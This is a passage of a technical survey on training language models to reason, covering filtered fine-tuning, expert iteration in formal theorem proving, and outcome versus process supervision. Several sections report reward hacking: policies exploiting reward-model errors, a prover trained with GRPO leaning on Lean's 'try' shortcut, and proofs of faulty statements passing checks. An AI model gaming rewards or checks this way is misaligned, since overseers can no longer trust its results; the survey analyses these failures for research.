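ReST-EM takes its name from ReST, which Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) tested on machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. In a "Grow" step, the model writes many translations and a trained reward model scores them. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the model on the translations in that batch scoring above a threshold, which rises with each step, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9. ReST-EM's rewards are only 0 or 1, so every threshold between them keeps the same samples, and it needs just one Improve step per batch.

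On a German-to-English benchmark, the average reward rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one Grow step and to 83.1 after a second. The same reward model selected the training data and scored the result, so part of the increase could come from exploiting its mistakes. But human raters preferred ReST's translations to those of the model trained only on human examples. Singh and colleagues found that starting a round from the previous model worked about as well on APPS as restarting from the pre-trained one, but restarting gave much better results on HumanEval.

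*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) sampled K replies to each chat prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, fine-tuned the model on these replies and repeated. The paper also showed why taking more samples per round brings diminishing returns. If no reward is larger than B, the best of K samples can beat the average sample by at most B · √(½ log K). Going from 8 samples to 32 raises this limit by only 29%. In the experiments, the reward rose from 0.77 before training to 2.18 with K = 8 and 2.33 with K = 32. Eight samples per round were therefore enough for most of the improvement, provided the loop ran for enough rounds, usually 10 to 18.

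TRICE addresses the weighting problem by maximizing log π, where π is the chance of a correct answer, instead of π itself, as STaR does. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so hard problems get the same weight as easy ones. To keep hard problems in training, TRICE stores one rationale for each problem, initially written with the answer as a hint. At every training step, the current model writes a new rationale for each problem in the batch, which replaces the stored one only if it is correct. The model then trains on the stored rationales that are correct.

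The full version of TRICE also learns from failures. It sets the weights using β, an estimate of the model's current success rate. If β is 0.9, a new correct rationale gets a weight of only 0.1. If the new rationale is wrong, training raises the probability of the stored correct rationale with a weight of 1 and lowers that of the wrong one with a weight of 0.9. So by 2023 researchers had combined an answer key with a penalty on wrong reasoning, which matters for whether o1's learning rule was new.

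On BIG-Bench Hard, this version raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 72.8%, compared with 64.6% for plain rejection sampling. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy less, from 72.8% to 74.7%, while plain rejection sampling with four samples per problem reached 77.9%, contrary to the paper's general claim that TRICE outperforms rejection sampling. All these experiments trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before the question, not the model's own parameters, so the ranking may differ under full fine-tuning.

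### Why the gains levelled off

In 2023, filtered fine-tuning seemed to add several points for little compute and then stop helping. How much of o1 it could explain depends partly on whether that plateau was a limit of the method itself.

Some of the evidence points to the method. Yuan and colleagues found that quadrupling the samples per problem from 25 to 100 raised the number of distinct solutions from LLaMA-7B only from 2.93 to 5.25. They expected further increases to need exponentially more samples, and each problem to have a maximum number of distinct solutions. Discarding failures also wastes information. TRICE's improvement from penalising them is direct evidence of this, although the GSM8K result shows that the penalty does not always help more than a few extra samples.

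There is also good evidence that the problem sets were too small. ReST-EM got worse sooner on APPS than on MATH, which has about three times as many problems, and training accuracy was still rising when it did. We would expect this from the EM argument, since a model that already fits its training problems can learn little more from them. LLaMA-33B's gain from other models' solutions also suggests that its own data had been the obstacle. New problems would probably have helped more than new solutions to old ones, but Yuan and colleagues point out that good new problems are hard to write.

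A small problem set can't be the whole explanation, however. According to Lambert, later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards goes over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, and the improvement still carries over to new ones. A likely difference is that the model writes new solutions on each pass, while filtered fine-tuning trains on a fixed set of them. Training on a fixed set can lead to memorisation. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* reports that by the end of STaR's training on 19 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the model reproduced its rationales almost perfectly, so the next round of greedy decoding was very likely to return the same ones. Sampling new solutions more often makes this less likely, and TRICE already did that.

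The effect of solution length is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied it. GSM8K problems are short, which leaves few ways to arrange the equations, and Dong and colleagues limited replies to 128 tokens. The maximum number of distinct solutions that Yuan and colleagues describe may therefore be due more to grade-school arithmetic than to filtering. A model that can write thousands of tokens has many more ways to reach an answer, because it can try several approaches and check its work. Lambert also reports that the later kind of reasoning training seems to have become practical only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, so a 2023 experiment with long solutions might have failed for that reason alone.

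The older methods also used very little computation. For LLaMA-7B, sampling 100 solutions per problem took about 10 GPU-hours and fine-tuning on the largest pool took 9, compared with 82,000 for pre-training. Lambert says that the methods before o1 "did not scale to the same level", which is true of how researchers used them. But his statement doesn't show how far filtered fine-tuning would have gone with a stronger model, many more problems and a much larger budget. The runs that plateaued had none of these, so they are weak evidence that the method has a limit.

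## Expert iteration in formal theorem proving

STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning choose among solutions that the model writes. Expert iteration adds a search procedure to find better solutions than the model would produce without search, then trains the model to imitate them. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the method for the board game Hex five years before STaR. By 2020, OpenAI was using a similar loop on mathematical proofs.

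### Tree search as the expert

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Anthony and colleagues trained a neural network, the apprentice, to pick moves without looking ahead. Their expert was Monte Carlo tree search, which plays 10,000 simulated games from a position and spends more of them on moves that have done well so far. Each round has four steps:

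1. The apprentice plays against itself, and a program collects positions from the games.
2. The expert searches from each position.
3. The researchers train a new apprentice to predict the result of the search.
4. They build the new apprentice into the search, which makes the expert stronger.

In step 3, the apprentice could learn only which move the expert chose. It did better when it learned how the expert had divided its simulations. If n(a) of the n simulations began with move a, and the apprentice gives that move probability p(a), training minimises

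L = −Σ (n(a)/n) · log p(a), summed over all moves.

Suppose the search gives one move 6,000 simulations, another 3,900, and the remaining moves 100 in total. The targets are 60%, 39% and 1%, so training penalizes the apprentice much less for preferring the second-best move than for preferring a blunder. A network trained on such percentages predicted the expert's chosen move about as well as one trained on the chosen move alone, but it was 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57% against the other network.

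In step 4, the search adds a bonus of 100 · p(a)/(n(a) + 1) to its estimate of each move. A move to which the apprentice assigns a probability of 50% starts with a bonus of 50, which falls to 0.5 after 99 simulations and 0.005 after 9,999. The apprentice therefore guides which moves the search tries first, but the results of the simulated games determine its final choice. Search with a trained apprentice won 97% of games against plain search. Plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% against the original.

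The final program learned without human games and beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. Expert iteration also trained a better network than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Anthony and colleagues point out that the expert's lead over the apprentice limits how much the apprentice can gain in one round, so a better search raises that limit.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians use proof assistants such as Lean and Metamath to write theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before it. Unless the checker has a bug, it accepts no false proof, so a loop that trains on checked proofs avoids the lucky guesses that got through STaR's filter. However, Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof or assume a new axiom, so evaluators have to rule out both. For example, *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counted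 a proof only if it used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

The checker does not verify that the formal statement matches the theorem its author had in mind. Asher and colleagues describe a case from a formal proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in geometry. One statement assumed that the convex hull of a family of tubes was equal to a plank, which is impossible. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so an AI agent's proof of the statement was valid but worthless. They also cite a review that found mismatches in more than half of miniF2F's formal statements. Such errors can affect training as well as test scores, because a statement with an impossible assumption may be easy to prove, and its proof will pass the filter.

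### GPT-f

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained a language model, GPT-f, on Metamath's main library, which has about 38,000 theorems and 3 million proof steps. The model reads a goal and writes one step towards proving it. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, it can apply the rule "if A = B and B = C, then A = C" with A = 3 + 2, B = 4 + 1 and C = 5. This leaves two subgoals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the library's definition of 5 proves the second. The original goal determines A and C but not B, so the model has to come up with 4 + 1 itself. Older automated provers were bad at inventing such terms, and Polu and Sutskever hoped that a language model would be better.

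GPT-f builds whole proofs by best-first search:

1. The theorem is the only open goal at the start.
2. The program takes the open goal that the model reached with the highest total probability and samples 32 steps for it.
3. It applies the valid steps and adds the resulting subgoals to the list.
4. It repeats this up to 128 times, or until it has a complete proof.

Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model writes the right one 10% of the time at each stage. An attempt at the whole proof would succeed once in 10 billion tries. With 32 samples per goal, the right step appears about 97% of the time, so a search that always picked the right goal to work on would find the whole proof about 70% of the time. Real searches spend much of their effort on dead ends, but sampling many candidates for each step is how a search can find proofs far more often than the model could alone.

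After the model searched for proofs of the training theorems, Polu and Sutskever retrained it on the human proofs and the ones it had found. They also trained it to predict whether a search would prove a given goal, using goals that earlier searches had proved or left unproved. The next round of searches used these predictions to choose which goal to expand. When a step leaves several subgoals, all of them need proofs, so the program multiplies their predicted chances of being proved. Two subgoals with chances of 90% and 50% get a combined value of 45%.

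| GPT-f with 774 million parameters | Held-out theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Trained on Metamath only | 31.6% |
| Pre-trained on web text, code and mathematics first | 42.6% |
| After two rounds, training on found proofs only | 43.2% |
| After two rounds, with predictions about goals as well | 47.2% |

For this model, training on found proofs alone added almost nothing. Most of the gain came from the predictions, which are trained on failed goals as well as proved ones. A smaller, 160-million-parameter model gained 3.6 points from found proofs alone and another 2.4 from the predictions. Pre-training added 11 points to the larger model's score, more than twice as much as the loop did.

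With larger searches and 32 attempts per theorem, GPT-f proved 56.2% of a separate test set, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system. Metamath's maintainers also accepted 23 of its proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones. However, Polu and Sutskever found that overfitting to the training theorems badly hurt later rounds of the loop, and they suspected that an overconfident model explored too little. LLaMA-33B may have had the same problem when it kept sampling near-identical solutions to GSM8K questions.

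OpenAI was already training a language model, GPT-f, on a verifiable reward four years before o1.

### A curriculum of statements without proofs

In theorem proving, a model learns nothing from attempting a statement that is far too hard for it. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent is always about as strong as the player. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) addressed it by giving the model many statements of varied difficulty. The model proves the easy ones first, and training on those proofs enables it to prove slightly harder ones. People only have to supply the statements, which take much less work to formalise than the proofs.

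They worked in Lean, where a single command, or tactic, can replace many Metamath steps, and proofs are typically about ten times shorter. They also changed the prediction that guides the search, having the model estimate how short a proof of each goal would be. In each round, they used the current model to search for proofs, then fine-tuned the same starting model on the human proofs and all the distinct steps found so far.

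Their first run used 25,000 theorems from mathlib, Lean's main library. Over eight rounds, the success rate of a single search on held-out library theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The starting model had already trained on human proofs of the same 25,000 theorems, so the loop added something those proofs lacked. By the end, the model had generated more than 90% of its training data.

Polu and colleagues also tested whether using all the computation for search would have worked as well. They ran a second loop that kept sampling from the starting model without retraining it. Expert iteration also uses computation for retraining and on the training theorems, so they estimated how well the search-only loop would have done with that computation added. Expert iteration still improved substantially faster.

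The adjusted curve is an extrapolation, and the expert-iteration curve counts every theorem that any of the successive models proved, which favours a varied set of models. But the final model alone proved 75.8% of the held-out theorems with 64 attempts per theorem, compared with 72.0% for the starting model, so combining models doesn't explain the whole gain.

To control difficulty more precisely, Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones, such as Cauchy–Schwarz, to depths from 0 to 6. They gave the model proofs of only 100 easy examples. After the same number of rounds, search alone had proved none of the 800 inequalities at depth 6, and expert iteration had proved six. They describe this as a new capability, but six is under 1% of the 800, and search alone might have found some of those proofs with much more compute.

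For miniF2F, they wrote formal versions of 327 problems by hand, mostly from textbooks for school competitions, and added them to the library theorems and inequalities. These are the results on its 244 test problems:

| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 25.9% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| After expert iteration on library theorems | 27.2% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
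| After expert iteration on all three sets | 29.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

The gain at 64 attempts is about seven problems, and the full run took around 2,000 days of computation on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Many of the 327 new statements were probably too hard to help, since the model proved only 100 of them. Polu and colleagues thought their models' main weakness was an inability to chain more than two or three non-trivial reasoning steps.

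Writing statements by hand is also slow. In 2022, Wu and colleagues had language models translate ordinary mathematics problems into a formal language (autoformalization) and ran expert iteration on the translations. In the same year, Lample and colleagues improved the search with HyperTree Proof Search, which adapts Monte Carlo tree search to proofs, where one step can leave several subgoals that all need proving, unlike a move in Hex, which leads to a single new position. The method needs a lot of computation. *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) left it out of the comparison because its published results used 64 searches per theorem, with 32 steps tried at each goal.

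### Informal thoughts before proof steps

GPT-f and its successors wrote formal steps with no explanation. In Lean-STaR, the model writes a short thought about the goal in ordinary language before choosing each tactic.

There were hardly any examples of such thoughts to learn from, so Lin, Sun and colleagues showed GPT-4 a goal and the tactic a human had used, and had it write a thought leading to that tactic. This is close to STaR's rationalization, except that a stronger model wrote the thoughts. The researchers fine-tuned their own model on these thoughts, sampled 32 proofs per theorem, kept the ones Lean accepted, and fine-tuned again.

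They also ran expert iteration without thoughts, which separates the two effects. These are the scores on miniF2F for InternLM2-Math-plus, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with 32 attempts per problem:

| | No expert iteration | One round of expert iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Without thoughts | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| With thoughts | 43.4% | 45.4% |

Each change added about two points with or without the other. A weaker base model showed the same pattern, rising from 29.5% to 30.7% with expert iteration alone, 32.8% with thoughts alone and 34.0% with both. The difference between 45.4% and 43.0% is only six problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the effect may also come from GPT-4o's knowledge of mathematics, since GPT-4o wrote the 140,000 thoughts used to train the stronger model.

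Best-first search worked badly once the model wrote thoughts. Lin, Sun and colleagues blame its ranking of goals by the model's average log-probability, which may be a poor measure of quality when most of the text is informal. They replaced the tree search with independent attempts, each of which proceeds step by step and tries again whenever Lean rejects a tactic. This gave up part of the search that had made the expert stronger than its apprentice.

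Lean checks the tactics but not the thoughts, so even a perfect proof checker gives only indirect feedback on the reasoning that led to a proof. In one successful proof, the thought contains an arithmetic mistake, which did no harm because Lean's automation carried out the calculation. The filter would still have kept that proof, including the faulty thought.

### Goedel-Prover and 1.78 million statements

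By 2025, researchers could translate problems by the million, and models could write a complete proof at once. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Goedel-Prover*. They trained two models to translate problems into Lean and used another language model to judge whether each translation kept the original meaning. They discarded translations that did not compile or that the judge usually rejected, and added 140,000 existing formal statements, for a total of 1.78 million statements.

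In each of eight rounds, Lin, Tang and colleagues sampled 16 complete proofs of each statement from the latest prover, checked them with Lean, and fine-tuned the base model on one correct proof of each statement proved so far. They call this expert iteration, but it has no tree search. It is essentially ReST-EM with a proof checker as the filter and a cap of one solution per problem instead of ten. Sampling for one round over the full set took six hours on 64 GPUs, and verification took another ten hours on 8,000 CPUs.

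Goedel-Prover solved 57.6% of miniF2F with 32 samples per problem, compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which was trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model. Reinforcement learning added only 1.8 points to that earlier prover, so training on more statements seems to have mattered more than changing the learning rule at this stage. However, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL also generated the proofs for Goedel-Prover's first round, so Goedel-Prover's data depended partly on reinforcement learning.

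Accuracy improved fairly steadily over the eight rounds, whereas ReST-EM gained little after two or three. The set of statements also grew between rounds, so repetition alone cannot explain the improvement. In a separate test, models trained on more statements did consistently better, which supports the view that small problem sets caused much of the earlier plateau.

Lin, Tang and colleagues then applied GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each sample against others for the same problem. It raised accuracy on miniF2F from 57.5% to 60.5% with 32 samples per problem, but only from 62.7% to 63.1% with 3,200. After training, the model used Lean's "try" command, which lets a proof continue even if a tactic fails, about three times as often. The researchers suspected that the model was overfitting to shortcuts and producing less varied proofs.

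Translation errors remained. One problem asks for a proof that x lies between 0 and 1 if log₁₀ x is a negative real number. The prover failed all 16 attempts at a version that assumed only that log₁₀ x is negative, but succeeded in 5 of 16 attempts at a version that assumed x = 10^a for some negative a. The first version is false in Lean, whose library defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value, so x = −0.5 is a counterexample. Lin, Tang and colleagues nonetheless present the difference as an effect of style.

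### Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and agents

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024, two months before o1. It combines a language model with the approach of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for learning board games through search and self-play. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof is closer to Anthony and colleagues' method than to STaR because it uses tree search.

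Several provers from 2025, including Kimina-Prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover, learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, with Lean's proof check as the reward. This is o1-style training with a stricter verifier. Other systems, such as Hilbert, use a general-purpose model to break a theorem into smaller ones and pass those to a specialised prover.

Progress since then is easiest to see on *PutnamBench*, which has 672 Lean versions of problems from the Putnam, the main undergraduate mathematics competition in North America. When the benchmark came out in 2024, provers could solve only a handful.

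| System | Date of result | Lean problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover | Early 2025 | 7 (1%) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | By September 2025 | 47 (7%) |
| Seed-Prover | By September 2025 | 331 (50%) |
| Hilbert | September 2025 | 462 (70%) |
| AlphaProof | By December 2025 | 56% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 580 (88%) |
| Aleph Prover | August 2026 | 672 (100%) |

The middle five results come from two Wizwand tables of published scores, *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025* and *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*. The last is Logical Intelligence's own claim about its prover, in *Aleph prover* (2026), but Asher and colleagues list several other systems reported to have solved all 672 problems. They describe miniF2F as effectively solved too.

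The table can't show how much of this progress came from reinforcement learning, because the systems differ in their base models, how they divide up problems, and how much computation they use. Goedel-Prover sampled 512 proofs per problem. Aleph Prover took about six hours and cost $74 per solved problem on average, with a maximum of $1,469, and its proofs used about 18 lemmas each.

Better general-purpose models probably account for part of the improvement. Lin, Tang and colleagues had o1-preview, an early version of o1, write proofs, then took outlines from them for a specialised prover to complete. This combination solved 76 of miniF2F's 244 validation problems, while the specialised prover solved 158 by itself. Hilbert divided the work similarly, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, and reached 70% on PutnamBench. It reached 13% with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, as the planner, according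 to Wizwand.

General-purpose models can now also write the proofs. In *The Three Horsemen*, G-Research reports that its best set-up for general coding agents proved 213 PutnamBench problems, enough for third place around December 2025. In 2026, Asher and colleagues gave seven general-purpose models one attempt at each of 52 lemmas from completed Lean projects, and every model proved at least 45. These results show that a team no longer has to run expert iteration itself to get a capable prover. Training on proofs may still be necessary, since these models' own training may have included plenty of Lean.

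Old competition problems have published solutions that a model may have seen, so new ones make a better test. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that a system of several cooperating agents proved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the December 2025 competition and the other four within days. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* now collects harder theorems, most of which mathematicians have already proved informally. Axiom's prover led the leaderboard in September 2026, with 264 theorems solved.

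## Checking the answer or checking each step

A proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof. No program can do this reliably for reasoning in ordinary language, so researchers who train models on informal solutions have to decide what to check. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, which is easy to check against an answer key. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, which at first required people to read the solutions. Researchers later found ways to approximate their judgements.

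### Two errors that cancel

Four $8 tickets with a quarter off the total cost $24. Suppose a model solves the problem like this:

| Step | Outcome feedback | Process feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of 8 is 2, so each ticket is $2 cheaper. | Right | Right |
| 8 − 2 = 5, so each ticket costs $5. | Right | Wrong |
| 4 × 5 = 24, so the tickets cost $24. | Right | Wrong |

The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer matches the answer key. Outcome supervision counts the solution as correct, and fine-tuning on it makes every step more probable, including 8 − 2 = 5. Process supervision marks the first step correct and the second wrong.

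The Python check in RFT would also have caught these errors, because both are in the arithmetic, but it would miss a mistake in meaning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example about a man who uses six face masks a day. Asked how many he uses every two days, their model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and correctly answered 12.

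Outcome feedback also gives little information about failures. If a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer, the label doesn't show which step was wrong. Training against the whole solution makes its good steps less likely along with the bad one. Working out which step is to blame is called credit assignment. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most samples on hard problems contain an error somewhere, so one more "wrong" label adds little.

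### Choosing samples and rewarding them

A trained verifier, also called a reward model, has two uses. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N solutions, the verifier scores them, and a program returns the one with the highest score. This does not change the model. The verifier can also supply the reward during training, so the model learns to write solutions that score well.

A verifier has to be more reliable for training than for selecting the best of several samples. Suppose one solution in 10,000 is wrong but gets a high score from the verifier. A set of 100 samples will include such a solution only about 1% of the time, so selection is fairly safe. If the same score is used as the reward, training makes each such solution more probable whenever it is sampled, and it may eventually become common. Training also shifts the model's samples away from those the verifier was trained on.

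Cobbe and colleagues used their verifiers only to choose among sampled solutions. Choosing from 100 samples helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Their verifier estimated the chance of a right answer after every token, and it eventually did better than one that scored only complete solutions. Verifiers did not help when there were few training problems, probably because they memorised the answers.

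Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier paired with a large solution-writing model worked much better than the reverse. They suggested that verifiers may rely on rough signs of quality instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. Such signs can be good enough for choosing among 100 samples, but a model trained on the verifier's scores could learn to produce those signs without reasoning any better.

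### Right answers and right reasoning on GSM8K

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome and process supervision in both uses, with a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong (final-answer error) and how often human raters found at least one wrong step in a solution whose final answer was right (what they call trace error).

Uesato and colleagues trained their outcome verifier on 96 samples per problem, which a program labelled using the answer key. For the process verifier, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. Because they had so few step labels, the researchers started this verifier from the outcome verifier's parameters.

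For reinforcement learning, they used expert iteration with three different ways of choosing the samples to train on:

- With the answer key, a program kept solutions that reached the right answer. This is STaR with 96 samples per problem and no hints.
- With the outcome-trained verifier, it kept the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions.
- With the process-trained verifier, it sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the best one and continued from there.

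The table shows the main results. Majority voting picks the most common final answer among the 96 samples, and adding a verifier weights each vote by the verifier's score.

| Training | Selection at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| STaR | Outcome-trained verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
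| Human solutions | Outcome-trained verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process-trained verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with outcome-trained verifier | Outcome-trained verifier | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with outcome-trained verifier | Outcome-trained verifier | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with process-trained verifier | Process-trained verifier | 12.9% | 3.8% |

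STaR gave almost as many right answers as training on human solutions, although it needed only a final answer for each problem. But its right answers came from faulty reasoning much more often, 19.8% of the time. These error rates are imprecise because raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. STaR's rate falls to 7.9% if both raters must find a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

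The outcome-trained verifier also lowered trace error, though it was never shown which steps were wrong. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that models find it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that these findings may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. In other domains, bad behaviour may be the easiest way to get a good result.

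The process-trained verifier was no better than the outcome-trained one as a training reward. When the trained models gave a single greedy answer, with no verifier to choose among samples, the error rate was 34.4% with process rewards and 31.2% with outcome rewards. The small number of human labels may explain why process rewards did no better.

The experiment is also a second test of STaR with a much stronger model. GPT-J got about 89% of GSM8K problems wrong after STaR. The 70-billion-parameter model's error rate fell from 54.3% to 36.4% with greedy decoding. It was already far better than GPT-J before any training, so most of the difference in their final scores comes from the starting model.

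### 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. A fine-tuned version of the GPT-4 base model wrote solutions to MATH problems, and people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a valid step that didn't help. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

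Labelling obvious failures would have wasted the labellers' time, so Lightman and colleagues mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier. The verifier must have scored at least one step in each of these solutions wrongly. The researchers retrained the verifier and chose new solutions ten times. In a separate simulation, where a large verifier replaced the human labellers, a similar selection strategy made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution.

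In most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first mistake in a solution. A process label for a wrong solution therefore adds only the location of that mistake to what an outcome label provides, and for a correct solution the two kinds of label are equivalent.

The process-trained verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplying these probabilities gives the solution's score. A solution with ten steps at 98% each scores 82%. If one of those steps drops to 10%, the score falls to about 8%, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. The product also favours short solutions, since twenty steps at 98% each score only 67%.

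Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500. Choosing from up to 1,860 samples per problem, the process-trained verifier picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems. The outcome-trained verifier did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process-trained verifier's lead grew with the number of samples. On questions from science and mathematics exams too recent for the base model to have seen, the process-trained verifier scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained verifier 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

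The two verifiers had been trained on different solutions, so this was not a clean comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical samples, using the large process-trained verifier in place of human labellers. One small verifier was trained on the large verifier's labels for every step, another on its labels for whole solutions, and a third on labels from the answer key. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels came second, ahead of the answer key, which counts solutions that are right by luck as correct. So it helped both to locate mistakes and to reject lucky solutions.

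These experiments also suggest why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers. A small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the advantage of step labels appeared as the data grew.

However, Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, and deliberately left that for later work. They gave it one round of filtered fine-tuning, just so that it would write one step per line. The 78.2% therefore measures selection among solutions and doesn't show that process rewards would train a better model. Because OpenAI had worked on process supervision, it was natural to guess that o1 learned to reason that way, but the paper is not evidence that it did.

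### Step labels without people

Human step labels are expensive, particularly when judging a step takes expert knowledge. Math-Shepherd, which Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in late 2023, replaced them with rollouts, which are completions sampled from a partial solution. As *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the approach, a step counts as reliable if continuations from it often reach the right answer. The procedure is:

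1. Cut a solution off after one of its steps.
2. Have a model complete it several times from that point.
3. Label the step with the share of completions that reach the known answer.
4. Repeat for the other steps, and train a verifier to predict the labels.

In the ticket problem, suppose that 7 of 8 completions reach $24 after the correct first step. After the second step, "each ticket costs $5", most completions will calculate 4 × 5 = 20, and perhaps 1 in 8 will reach $24 through another mistake. The label falls from 0.875 to 0.125, which locates the first error without a human reader. The third step already gives the final answer, which matches the key, so it gets a label of 1 even though its multiplication is wrong.

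The label measures the completing model's chance of success, not whether the step is correct. A correct step can get a low label because the model can't finish the problem, and a wrong step can get a high one if the model usually notices the mistake and recovers. The method also needs many samples, since a ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes up to 80.

Wang, Li and colleagues also used the verifier as a training reward, which raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, an open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. Process rewards can therefore work in reinforcement learning, at least for small models and short solutions. Math-Shepherd extracts more information from outcome supervision, but all its labels still come from an answer key, so it can't be used on problems whose answers nobody knows.

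V-STaR (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) improved the verifier by using solutions that STaR throws away. The solution-writing model trains as in STaR, but both correct and incorrect samples go into the verifier's training set, where each pair contains a right solution a and a wrong solution b to the same problem x. The verifier is itself a language model, and training minimises

−log σ(β · [log(p(a | x)/p₀(a | x)) − log(p(b | x)/p₀(b | x))]).

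Here p is the verifier's probability for a solution, p₀ is the probability before this training, β controls the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The bracketed term starts at 0. If training doubles the probability of a and halves that of b, the term rises to log 4, and with β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The method is called direct preference optimization, and people more often use it to train chat models on human preferences.

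In later rounds, the verifier trains on mistakes from a better model, which are usually harder to spot. At test time, the verifier chooses among sampled solutions. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues reported accuracy gains of 4% to 17% over earlier self-improvement and verification methods on mathematics and programming problems. They used wrong solutions to train only the verifier, whereas TRICE had used them to train the reasoning model directly.

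### Why DeepSeek-R1 used neither process rewards nor tree search

DeepSeek's R1 recipe includes a short account of methods that had not worked. R1 learned to reason mainly from answer keys and automatic tests, and the researchers gave three reasons for not using a process reward model:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels don't scale.
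- A trained reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, where the policy learns to exploit its mistakes. Retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the process.

They still considered such models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but they objected that the benefit during large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation. This is consistent with Lightman and colleagues' results, which concerned only selection.

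Checking each step is also harder with long chains of thought. A wrong step in a short solution is a defect, but in a long chain the model may try an approach, find that it fails and go back. A verifier that penalised the failed attempt might discourage useful exploration. Checking only the final answer doesn't penalise the failed attempt if that answer is right.

The R1 researchers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the expert in Hex. Text can continue in vastly more ways than a game has legal moves, so they limited how far the search could expand each point, and it then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a second model to judge partial solutions, and they found it hard to train one accurate enough. As a result, the search did not improve from round to round as it had in board games. They added that these failures did not prove that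 either approach could not produce good reasoning models.

Later work has improved process verifiers but has not settled whether they are worth using as rewards. *MM-PRM*, which covers problems with images as well as text, describes tree search as the most effective way to produce step labels at scale. But *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that labels from rollouts generally produced worse verifiers than labels from people or from another language model acting as a judge. It also criticised best-of-N tests that grade only the final answer, because a verifier can do well on them while accepting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps.

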